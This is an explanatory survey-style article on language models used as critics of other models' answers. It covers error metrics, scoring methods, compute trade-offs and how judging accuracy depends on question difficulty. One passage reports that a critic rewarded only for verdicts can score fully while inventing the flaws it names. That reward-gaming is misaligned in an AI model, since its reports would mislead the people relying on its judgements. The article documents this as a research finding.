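# Language models as critics of other models' answers: off-the-shelf and fine-tuned critics, precision and recall

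## What is a critic model, and how are its verdicts scored?

A critic is a language model that reads a question and another model's answer and decides whether the answer is correct. Many researchers call it a verifier or a judge. When checking by hand costs too much, developers use critics to pick one answer from many candidates, grade models in an evaluation, or supply the reward signal for reinforcement learning. Off-the-shelf critics are general models prompted to judge answers, while fine-tuned critics are trained further on answers already marked right or wrong. Both kinds make mistakes, so anyone who relies on a critic needs to know how often it accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones.

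Scoring a critic's verdicts requires a question, a model that answers it, and a ground-truth label recording whether the answer is correct. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) write this setup as a set of functions. The answering model (their "solver") turns a problem x into a solution y. The critic takes the pair (x, y) and returns 1 to accept the solution or 0 to reject it. A separate indicator, c(x, y), equals 1 if y is a correct solution and 0 if it is not. The critic never sees c, and every score below comes from comparing its verdicts with c.

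The label can come from an answer key, a set of tests, a proof check or an expert, and it can be wrong. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 models to judge hardware-description code against its specification, and used simulation to label which designs were buggy. Six of the 120 designs were labelled buggy but worked correctly, and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Before Mahmud removed them, these six accounted for half of all the bugs the models appeared to miss.

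### Critics, checkers and critiques

A critic in this sense judges a response without an answer key. A reference-based checker also receives the correct answer, and only has to decide whether the response agrees with it. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write the critic's task as R(q, r), where q is the question and r is the response, and the checker's as R(q, gt, r), where gt is the ground-truth answer. Researchers often call both "judges", although the critic's task is much harder. Yan and colleagues tested 12 models on 2,000 answers, half of them correct, with and without the reference answer in the prompt. Eleven models lost between about 6 and 19 percentage points of accuracy without it. Qwen3-32B, for instance, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, where random guessing would score 50%.

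The gap persists in newer and stronger models. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 4,530 answers to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, whose correct answers can be calculated from 45,441 device records. With the answer key, the model accepted 0.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 2.3% of the correct ones. Without the key, it accepted 11.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 30.7% of the correct ones. Giving it retrieved literature passages instead of the key hardly helped, since eight passages are not enough to determine a median taken over hundreds of papers. A model's published accuracy with the key is therefore weak evidence of how well it works as a critic.

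*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the minimal hypothesis that a critic without an answer key in effect solves the question again and accepts the answer if it matches its own. If so, a model is no better informed as a critic than as a solver. The hypothesis covers questions with a single answer, judged without a rubric or outside evidence. It fits factual recall, where checking takes the same knowledge as answering, better than Sudoku, where a filled-in grid is far quicker to check than to produce. Lu and colleagues found that critics helped more on Sudoku and mathematics than on factual recall.

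Many critics also write a critique, an explanation of what is wrong or why the answer is correct. A critic can reach the right verdict but explain it wrongly. Mahmud audited 1,309 cases in which a model had rightly called a module buggy and found that 94% of the explanations named the real defect. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, called 74% of the buggy modules buggy but correctly explained only 41% of them. The gap is larger for mathematical proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) first scored models on whether they rejected invalid proofs, then also required the written rationale to agree with the experts'. This requirement lowered the share of invalid proofs that counted as properly rejected by 12.3 points on average.

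A critic trained only on its verdicts can earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They added a second model to check whether the reported flaws exist. The second model's average quality grade for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the critic's proof scores stayed the same. Measuring verdicts alone would therefore have missed the improvement.

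### The four outcomes

A verdict is either acceptance or rejection and an answer is either correct or wrong, so each judged answer falls into one of four cells. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, report all four for critics in a debate experiment, where one model proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model then rules on the answer. In one pairing the proposer and the critic were both Claude Opus 4.6, and the weaker model was Opus 4.5. The questions came from ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles in which an answer counts as correct only if every cell matches a hidden target. The critic judged 119 answers:

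| | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepts | true acceptance: 70 (58.8%) | false acceptance: 24 (20.2%) |
| Critic rejects | false rejection: 2 (1.7%) | true rejection: 23 (19.3%) |

The percentages in the cells are shares of all 119 answers. The usual measures divide by a row or a column instead, and each answers a different question about the critic:

| Measure | Definition | Opus 4.6 critic |
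|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of accepted answers that are correct | 70 / 94 = 74% |
| Recall | share of correct answers that the critic accepts | 70 / 72 = 97% |
| False acceptance rate | share of wrong answers that the critic accepts | 24 / 47 = 51% |
| False rejection rate | share of correct answers that the critic rejects | 2 / 72 = 3% |
| Error-detection precision | share of rejected answers that are wrong | 23 / 25 = 92% |
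| Error-detection recall | share of wrong answers that the critic rejects | 23 / 47 = 49% |

The measures overlap, because recall and the false rejection rate add up to 1, as do error-detection recall and the false acceptance rate. A cell's share of all judgements is easy to mistake for a rate. The critic accepted half of the wrong answers, although these false acceptances make up only 20% of all the judgements here. The denominators are also small, so three false rejections instead of two would have lowered the error-detection precision from 92% to 88%.

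The same tendency to accept answers appears in all five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, which also include competitive-programming problems. The first two columns of figures below are their shares of all answers, and the other columns are calculated from their four cells.

| Critic and task | False acceptances | False rejections | Precision | Recall | Error-detection recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
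| Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | 8.3% | 0.8% | 88% | 99% | 78% |
| Opus 4.6, puzzles | 20.2% | 1.7% | 74% | 97% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-120B, code | 17.3% | 3.0% | 79% | 96% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, code | 7.2% | 3.5% | 91% | 95% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 13.0% | 10.7% | 81% | 84% | 63% |

Most answers were correct in every pairing, so the critics had more chances to reject wrongly than to accept wrongly, yet they produced more false acceptances. This may be partly because each critic was judging answers from its own model. Lu and colleagues found that critics accept wrong answers more readily when those answers resemble what the critics would have written. Some critics make the opposite error more often. Mahmud's reviewers, who saw equal numbers of correct and buggy modules, rejected correct code 325 times and missed a bug 59 times.

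### Which answers count as positive

Precision and recall come from classification, where the class one is looking for is called "positive". Researchers who study critics disagree about which class that is. Lu and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues treat correct answers as positive. So do *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), where the positive prediction is passing a solution on to human reviewers, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which uses "sensitivity" for the share of correct answers that are accepted.

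Other papers measure how well critics detect errors. *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of critique across 15 datasets, defines precision as the share of answers classified as wrong that are actually wrong, and recall as the share of wrong answers that are classified as wrong. In the terms above, these are error-detection precision and recall. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) follows the same convention.

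The meaning of precision and recall depends on whether correct answers or errors count as positives. That 2024 work reports that strong models detect errors with high precision but low recall, which describes a lenient critic whose objections are usually right but which misses many errors. A reader who assumed that correct answers were the positives would instead picture a strict critic that accepts few answers and is nearly always right when it does. For example, the same 119 verdicts from the Opus 4.6 critic give 74% precision and 97% recall with correct answers as positives, but 92% precision and 49% recall with errors as positives.

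The meaning of "false positive" also depends on which verdict counts as positive. Elasky and colleagues describe a critic that worked out a puzzle's rule and predicted the exact row that the answer contained, then misread a 6 in that row as a 7 and rejected the correct answer. They call this a false positive, but it is a false negative under their own convention, which treats agreement as the positive verdict. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid the problem because they name the verdict itself. Mahmud treats buggy code as the positive class but reports the two rates under these plainer names, so readers can understand the results whichever convention they have in mind.

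### Why precision depends on the mix of answers

The false acceptance rate looks only at wrong answers, and recall only at correct ones. Precision mixes the two groups, and so it also depends on the base rate, the share of correct answers among those judged. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and a for the false acceptance rate. Correct answers that the critic accepts make up b × r of the total, and wrong answers that it accepts make up (1 − b) × a. Therefore

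precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × a)

A critic's precision depends on how many of the answers it judges are correct, even if its recall and false acceptance rate stay the same. For example, a critic with recall 0.9 and a false acceptance rate of 0.2 might judge 1,000 answers from a strong answering model, 800 of them correct. It accepts 720 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, so its precision is about 0.95. If it judges 1,000 answers to harder questions, only 200 of them correct, it accepts 180 correct answers and 160 wrong ones, and its precision drops to 0.53. The share of rejected answers that are wrong rises from about 67% in the first case to 97% in the second.

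The same relation is simpler in odds. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by r / a, which is 4.5 here. Odds of 4 to 1 become 18 to 1, and odds of 1 to 4 become slightly better than even. For the Opus 4.6 critic, an acceptance multiplies the odds by about 1.9 and a rejection divides them by about 18. The second figure is rough because it rests on only two false rejections. A critic's rejections can therefore be informative even when its acceptances add little.

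Lu and colleagues call the difference between precision and the base rate the "verifier gain". It is the expected improvement in accuracy from sampling answers until the critic accepts one. In the worked example, the gain is 0.15 on the easier questions and 0.33 on the harder ones. The gain is larger on the harder questions, where most answers are wrong, even though the answers the critic accepts there are less likely to be correct.

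The solar-cell questions are a real example of a low base rate, since only 20.4% of the answers were correct. Claude Opus 5.5 without the key had a recall of 69.3% and a false acceptance rate of 11.1%. By the formula, its precision was about 62%, so nearly four in ten of the answers it accepted were wrong. On a set of answers that were 80% correct, the same two rates would give a precision of 96%.

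When few answers are correct, the total number a critic accepts can also hide its errors. With the retrieved passages but no answer key, Opus 5.5 accepted 20.8% of all answers, almost exactly the true share of correct ones. Han and colleagues call the match a mirage, because the model had rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted about as many wrong ones. Its acceptance rate matched the average accuracy on this set only by luck, and its individual verdicts were a poor guide to which answers to trust.

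The formula works for a new base rate only if r and a stay the same, and they may not, because they are averages over a particular collection of answers. Opus 5.5 without the key accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from a system that queried the device database directly, compared with 6% to 11% of those from systems that searched text. A new answering model can change the kind of mistakes as well as their number, and then the old rates no longer apply.

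### Single-number scores and critics that never look

It is awkward to compare critics on two rates at once, so most researchers condense them into one number. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the label. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as

F1 = 2 × true acceptances / (2 × true acceptances + false acceptances + false rejections)

when correct answers are the positives. True rejections appear nowhere in it. Macro-F1 computes F1 once with correct answers as positives and once with wrong answers as positives, and averages the two. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and error-detection recall. Youden's J is recall minus the false acceptance rate, which carries the same information as balanced accuracy on a scale where guessing scores 0. Cohen's kappa, which Han and colleagues report, is agreement with the label corrected for the agreement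 that chance would produce.

A good way to test any such score is to compute it for a critic that ignores the answer. The scores below compare the Opus 4.6 critic, on its 119 puzzle answers, with a rule that accepts everything and a rule that rejects everything.

| Score | Opus 4.6 critic | Accept everything | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 61% | 39% |
| F1, correct answers as positives | 84% | 75% | 0% |
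| F1, wrong answers as positives | 64% | 0% | 57% |
| Macro-F1 | 74% | 38% | 28% |
| Balanced accuracy | 73% | 50% | 50% |

An F1 of 84% is less impressive when accepting every answer gets 75%. Accepting every answer always gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of answers that are correct, so its F1 approaches 1 as the answering model improves. Similarly, Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 over accuracy because accuracy would reward a judge that defaults to one verdict.

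In *CriticBench*, Lin and colleagues compare each model with random guessing, which scores an F1 of 50.80 because 51.63% of the answers in the benchmark are wrong. Rejecting every answer would score about 68. Of the 17 models in their main results, only GPT-4 beat 68 consistently, and GPT-3.5 beat it under one of three prompts. Several models beat random guessing but scored lower than rejecting every answer would. Rejecting too few answers also lowers F1 sharply. Under one prompt, Vicuna-13b rejected just 4.8% of the answers, so it cannot have caught more than about a tenth of the errors, and it scored 11.84.

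A score's name doesn't always show how it is calculated. Kong and colleagues report a "Balanced F1", which is the harmonic mean of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of invalid proofs rejected. This differs from both F1 and macro-F1. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two values, and a critic that accepts every proof scores zero. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs and rejected 37.9% of the invalid ones, for a Balanced F1 of 54.4. Its balanced accuracy, the simple average of the two shares, would be about 67.

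Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that the standard metric should be balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, because it does not depend on the base rate or on which class is called positive. They are concerned with judges used to compare how often different models do something. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are constant across models, the difference it measures between two models equals the true difference multiplied by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), so a judge with a higher J shows real differences more clearly. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 responses violate a safety policy. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses, while Judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. B scores higher on F1 and accuracy, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy.

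The case for balanced accuracy is persuasive for comparing models, but weaker when someone intends to act on each verdict. Judge A finds 16 more violations than Judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, and whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful a missed violation is compared with a false alarm. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how far to trust an acceptance. The critic with recall 0.9 and false acceptance rate 0.2 has a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on both sets of 1,000 answers, even though 5% of its acceptances are wrong on one set and 47% on the other.

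## How does a language model turn a judgement into a score?

The measures in the previous section treat each verdict as a yes or no. But a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. A developer can base the score on the word the critic writes, the probability of that word, an average over several attempts, or a number from an extra layer added to the model. These options differ in how much computation they need, how often they give two answers the same score, and whether they have a threshold to adjust.

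One school problem from *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) can illustrate all of these methods. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10, and to Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each with 20% off for the pair. The answer to be judged misses the word "each", so it puts the pair's price at $8 and Tim's saving at $42. The pair actually costs $16, so he saves $34.

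### A written verdict

The simplest method is to prompt the critic to check the answer step by step and end with a one-word verdict ("correct" or "incorrect", or "Yes" or "No"), which a program then reads. Zhang and colleagues' critic worked through the cable answer, calculated $16 for the pair and ended with "No".

An accept-or-reject verdict has only two values, so there is no threshold to move. Accepted answers also tie, so if the critic accepts 20 of 32 candidates, a developer can't use its verdicts to pick the best one. Each verdict requires a full written critique, which can be as long as the answer itself. Some models also fail to give a verdict. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, found that their base model, before any fine-tuning, sometimes repeated the instructions or the answer instead of judging it. A prompt can also ask for a confidence figure, but a threshold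 on that figure is useful only if the figure helps predict whether the answer is correct.

### The probability of the verdict word

Zhang and colleagues argue for training critics by ordinary next-word prediction, so that the verdict is just another word for the model to write. They fine-tuned models to follow the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" with the right word, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, also remove the probability that falls on other words:

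score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If a critic gave "Yes" a probability of 0.2 and "No" 0.6 on the cable answer, the score would be 0.25. Lee and colleagues accept answers that score above 0.5, but a user can choose any threshold. Exact ties are rare. The critic only has to process the question and answer and compute one token. *GenPRM* (2025) uses the same probability to score each step of a solution.

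A critic used this way cannot work anything out before it answers. Zhang and colleagues found that it selected answers about as well as a critic that outputs only a number, or slightly better. Writing a critique first helped much more, but it also makes the probability depend heavily on the conclusion of that one critique. Once the critic has written that the pair costs $16, "Yes" becomes very unlikely. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured a similar effect when GPT-4o graded responses in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025). On one benchmark, writing a brief explanation before the grade cut the average standard deviation of the grade distribution from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1.

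To recover some of the lost uncertainty, Zhang and colleagues sample K critiques, usually 32, and average the probability of "Yes" that follows each one:

score = (1/K) × Σ P(Yes | question, answer, critique k)

The cable answer scores 0.0015. This scoring method is called "majority voting", although it averages probabilities instead of counting votes. The choice of threshold matters in less clear-cut cases. A wrong equation for a line scored 0.438, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects it and one of 0.4 accepts it. When a critic of this kind chose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers to grade-school problems, the share solved rose from 73% to 93.4%, but this required 32 critiques for every answer.

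### An expected value over a graded scale

A critic can also give a grade, say from 1 to 5. The usual practice is to take the grade that the model writes, which is normally the most probable one. Suppose that a critic's probabilities for the cable answer are 0.5 for a grade of 5, 0.3 for a 4 and 0.2 for a 2. For a correct answer of $34, they are 0.9 for a 5 and 0.1 for a 4. The critic writes "5" both times and the two answers tie, even though it was much less sure about the first. *TrustJudge* (2025) traces many inconsistencies between scores to this step, which turns different distributions into the same grade. The expected value keeps them apart:

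score = Σ P(grade g) × g

This gives 4.1 for the wrong answer and 4.9 for the right one. If the only grades are 0 for "No" and 1 for "Yes", the expected value is the probability of "Yes".

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use the expected value with off-the-shelf models and a 20-level scale. They also average over repeated evaluations and over separate criteria, such as whether the output has the right format. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on pairs of attempts, one successful and one failed, at command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench V2. With single written grades, 26.7% of the pairs tied, and 5.5% still tied after averaging 16 evaluations. The expected value produced no ties and ranked 74.7% of the pairs correctly after one evaluation, about as many as the written grades did after 16. Averaging the expected value over 16 evaluations raised this to 77.5%.

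One pair shows what happens to the ties. An agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. The successful attempt compared the new output with the original's, while the failed one made its comparison on an altered copy of the database. The critic's reasoning identified the flaw but described it mildly, as if it were a minor difference. Kwok and colleagues scored this pair 100 times:

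| Score used | Right attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written grade, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected value, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected value, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Whenever the written grades for the two attempts differed, they ranked the attempts correctly. The expected value broke the ties mostly in the right direction, but it also introduced 31 wrong rankings. It is therefore a good choice for someone who must pick one of the two attempts, but a worse choice for someone who could check ties by hand.

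Asking for finer grades does not remove ties if the program still reads only the most probable grade. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave both responses the same grade on 17% of pairs with nine levels and 20% with 99. Where the nine-level grades tied, the expected value picked the response people preferred 72% of the time, so the distribution held extra information. Across their tests, the expected value beat the written grade in 92 of 120 cases, although the labels record preference rather than correctness. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also finds that scores based on the distribution usually do better, but that the best range of grades varies by model and dataset, so the advantage of 20 levels may not carry over to other tasks.

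Kwok and colleagues' method improves the choice among candidates, but the gains are limited. With five attempts per task from GPT-5.5, it raised success on Terminal-Bench V2 from 83.1% to 86.5%, about 38% of the gain possible with a perfect selector, which would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it raised success from 76.1% to 78.2%, about 25% of the possible gain, with a perfect selector reaching 84.4%. These results required eight repeats for each of three criteria.

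To accept or reject answers by their expected grade, the user has to choose a threshold using labelled answers, because a grade of 15 out of 20 does not mean a 75% chance of being correct. Kwok and colleagues also show the critic two attempts side by side, so their grades are better suited to ranking answers than to accepting or rejecting a single one.

The method also needs token probabilities, which the public interfaces of some leading models do not provide. As a workaround, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the reasoning, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash read it and supply the grade distribution. This ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly after one evaluation, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own written grades, which tied on 10.9% of pairs.

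### The share of critiques that accept

Counting verdicts needs no access to probabilities. Yang and colleagues sample M critiques of each answer, each ending in "True" or "False", and define the score of answer i as the share that accept it:

w_i = (number of critiques of answer i that end in "True") / M

They use M = 16 critiques per answer. If two of the 16 critiques missed the mistake in the cable answer, its score would be 0.125. The score can take only 17 values, so ties are common, especially at 0 and 1, where all the critiques agree. A threshold can still be applied to the score, but it can only be adjusted in steps of one sixteenth. Judging 16 candidates takes 256 critiques.

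Yang and colleagues use these scores to weight a vote among the candidates. Each candidate adds its score, w_i, plus 0.15 to the total for its final answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. Suppose that ten of 16 candidates for the cable problem give $42 and score 0.125 each, while six give $34 and score 0.875 each. A plain majority vote would pick $42, but the weighted totals are 2.75 for $42 and 6.15 for $34, so the correct answer, $34, wins. The system then averages the scores of the candidates that gave the winning answer, and declines to answer if the average is below a threshold of 0.20. If all 16 candidates had given $42 with a score of 0.125, it would have declined.

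To train this critic, they first showed a small instruction-tuned model the correct solution and had it write critiques, telling it not to mention that solution. They kept the critiques whose verdicts matched the label. In a manual check of small samples, about 77% to 80% of the critiques were sound, so some of the training text reached the right verdict for a bad reason. They fine-tuned a base model on these critiques and then applied reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts. The reinforcement learning used equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, because when about 75% of the answers were wrong, the critic drifted towards always writing "False".

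The weighted vote reached 58.2% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks combined when the answering model and critic each had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 55.7% for a plain majority vote. With 7-billion-parameter models, the weighted vote reached 63.0% and the majority vote 61.8%. Before reinforcement learning, the critic did no better than the majority vote at the smaller size and only slightly better at the larger one.

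The critic gained more from declining to answer than from choosing better answers. Yang and colleagues' "honesty score" gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, averaged and multiplied by 100. With the smaller models, the score rose from 11.4 with a majority vote to 32.7 with the critic. With the larger models, it rose from 23.6 to 31.3. A system that always answers scores twice its percentage accuracy minus 100, so the critic's better choices alone would have given 16.4 and 26.0. The rest of the gain came from declining. The majority vote always answered in this test, although it could have declined whenever the vote was split. A fairer comparison varies the threshold for declining, and there the critic still did better than Skywork-o1-PRM, a critic that outputs numbers.

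### A number from a trained output layer

Another common way to fine-tune a critic is to make it output a single number, often by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small one. Zhang and colleagues trained such a critic for comparison, and it gave the wrong cable answer a score of 0.999. Computing the score takes one pass over the question and answer, and two answers almost never get the same score. But the same input always gives the same number, so the user cannot correct a mistake by sampling again.

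Whether the number has a natural threshold depends on the training. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, so 0.5 is a sensible starting point. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, instead trained theirs to rank. For each pair of a correct response with score r_i and a wrong one with score r_j, the main part of the loss is

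−log σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the correct response moves further ahead of the wrong one. Only the difference matters, so adding 3 to both scores changes nothing. An additional penalty keeps the scores near zero, but no particular value marks the line between correct and wrong. A user who wants to accept or reject single answers has to find that line with labelled data.

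### Reasoning critics and number-only critics on the same budget

Critics that write out their reasoning judge better than critics that don't, if computing is not limited. Lee and colleagues trained both kinds from the same base models and compared them across 14 subject areas. The most robust critic wrote a critique of the whole answer before giving its verdict, and its score was averaged over ten critiques. Critics that wrote a separate verdict for each step did worse, partly because their errors add up over long answers.

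Montgomery and colleagues asked which kind is the better use of a fixed budget. A 32-billion-parameter model generated candidate answers to AIME2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. One critic was their own 1.5-billion-parameter model that outputs a number. The other was Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter model that writes reasoning. For 32 candidates, the average times per problem were:

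| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Generating the candidates | 1,434 s |
| Number-only critic | 1.66 s |
| Reasoning critic, two critiques per candidate | 3,424 s |

Choosing the candidate that the number-only critic scored highest gave 60.8% accuracy, less than the 66.6% from a plain majority vote. Combining the critic's scores with the vote gave up to 69.1%. This combination takes almost no compute, so nearly the whole compute budget can be used to generate more candidates. It beat the reasoning critic, which also used the vote, at every budget below 22.5 minutes or about 2.2 × 10^16 arithmetic operations per problem. Above that, extra candidates added little and the reasoning critic did better.

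The largest gap, 15.3 percentage points, came at 13.8 minutes. By the reported timings, the reasoning method had produced and checked only one or two candidates by then, while the faster method had about 16. The gap had shrunk to 2.8 points by 15.7 minutes. The two critics differed greatly in size, so the written reasoning alone does not explain the difference in speed. The result applies to developers who can use the saved time to produce and check more candidates. For someone with a single answer to check, the more accurate critic may be worth the wait.

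### Judging several candidates together

The number-only critics above read one answer at a time, so their input doesn't show that most other attempts at the cable problem gave $34. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a small critic that reads the answering model's internal representations of all the candidates at once and gives each a probability of being correct. On AIME problems with 64 candidates, its Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the 0-or-1 label) was about half that of a similar critic given one candidate at a time. The same design trained on single candidates did not show this improvement, so the gain came from reading the candidates together.

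On AMC12, another mathematics competition, the critic that scores candidates together reached 58.7% accuracy when its top choice was taken from 64 candidates, against 55.2% for the best critic that scored each one separately. It took 0.006 seconds to judge 16 candidates, while a model that writes out its comparison took about 130 seconds. The gains were clear only with 16 or more candidates, and Kim and colleagues tested only mathematics. The critic also needs access to the answering model's internals. Its score for an answer depends on the other candidates in the set, so whether the answer passes a given threshold can change from one set to another.

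## How well do off-the-shelf critics tell right answers from wrong ones?

An off-the-shelf critic's error rates depend on the question and on the model that answered it, so no single accuracy figure describes the critic. Zhou, Xu and colleagues measured both effects in *Variation in Verification* (2025). They used 15 models (GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters), each as both an answering model and a critic. Their 12 benchmarks contain 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 ordinary-language reasoning questions. Every model answered every problem 64 times. A problem's difficulty score is the share of these attempts that were correct, averaged over the models, so a low score means a hard problem. The critics then judged eight answers per problem from each model, half of them correct where possible, and wrote out their reasoning before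 each verdict.

### Hard questions and strong answering models

Critics accepted a steadily larger share of correct answers as the problems got easier, across model families and in all three subject areas. The share of wrong answers they caught showed no consistent trend with difficulty, so the extra mistakes they make on hard problems are mostly rejections of correct answers.

Zhou and colleagues trace many of these rejections to critics that solve the problem themselves and compare the results, as hypothesized in the first section. If the critic's own solution is wrong, it rejects a correct answer. To test this, they had GPT-4.1-mini look for solving mistakes in GPT-4o's critiques. On hard problems, it found mistakes in 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections. The rest may have other causes, although GPT-4.1-mini may also have missed some mistakes.

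The strength of the answering model mainly affects how often critics accept wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues compared wrong answers only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so that strong and weak models were judged on the same questions. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the critics showed the same pattern. Their recall of right answers was mostly above 70% and rose slightly as the answering models got stronger.

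Wrong answers from weak models are often easy to spot because they contradict themselves, contain basic arithmetic mistakes or stop without a final answer. Zhou and colleagues found fewer of these surface errors in the wrong answers of stronger models. A strong model that overlooks a case at the start tends to reason consistently from there, so none of the later steps looks wrong. Faulty answer keys may also make strong models' errors seem harder to detect. A strong model makes few real errors, so correct answers marked wrong would make up a larger share of its supposed errors.

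Unlike the other critics, two reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before their verdict, caught more errors on easier problems than on harder ones. But they still caught fewer errors when the answering model was stronger. All the models in this study are now well behind the best available, so the percentages are out of date. The relation between critics and the models they judge matters more, because the judged models have improved too.

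### Does a critic need to be able to solve the question?

Averaged over all problems, a critic's balanced accuracy rises almost linearly with the share of problems it can solve. On medium problems, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, the relation was also close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard problems, which they solved 10% to 30% of the time, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% in mathematics and hardly rose in the other two subject areas. For example, on mathematics problems in the 20% to 30% band, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%.

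Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly all of the easiest problems, but their balanced accuracy as critics differed by about ten points. A critic that can solve a problem may still miss a subtle mistake in someone else's solution.

On hard reasoning questions, some critics did worse than a coin flip. Zhou and colleagues explain this by the same habit of solving and comparing. Suppose that a question has k options, and that the critic picks the right one with probability s and spreads its wrong picks evenly over the rest. It accepts a correct answer only if its own pick is right, so its recall is s. It always rejects a wrong answer if its own pick is right. If its pick is wrong, it still rejects the answer whenever the two differ, which has probability (k − 2)/(k − 1). Therefore

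balanced accuracy = ½ × [s + s + (1 − s) × (k − 2)/(k − 1)]

If a critic always picks wrongly among three options, its recall is 0 and its error-detection recall is 50%, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. With ten options, balanced accuracy would be about 44%. The formula gives 50% when s = 1/k, so a critic of this kind falls below chance when it answers the question less accurately than random guessing. This can happen when one wrong option is especially plausible. If the answering model picks the same option, the critic does even worse.

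Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested, question by question, how a model's ability to solve a question relates to its ability to judge answers to it. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. They first corrected the MT-Bench reference answers, which GPT-4 had written, because 15 of the 40 were wrong or badly reasoned. Three annotators marked each of 1,200 responses from six models, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear consensus.

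Five of the six models then each judged the responses with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, and with the human-written answer as the reference. In the last case, the judge is a reference-based checker, not a critic. The table shows agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It separates the questions that the judge had answered correctly from those it had not.

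| Judge | Judge's own answer was | No reference | Own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | correct | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | correct | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | correct | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
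| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | correct | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | wrong | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, no judge did much better than chance on the questions it had answered wrongly. With the human answer in the prompt, agreement on the same questions rose to between 0.56 and 0.81, as the last column shows. This suggests that the judges could read and compare the responses well enough but lacked the right answer, rather than that these questions were simply harder to judge. The values are uncertain by up to 0.14 either way.

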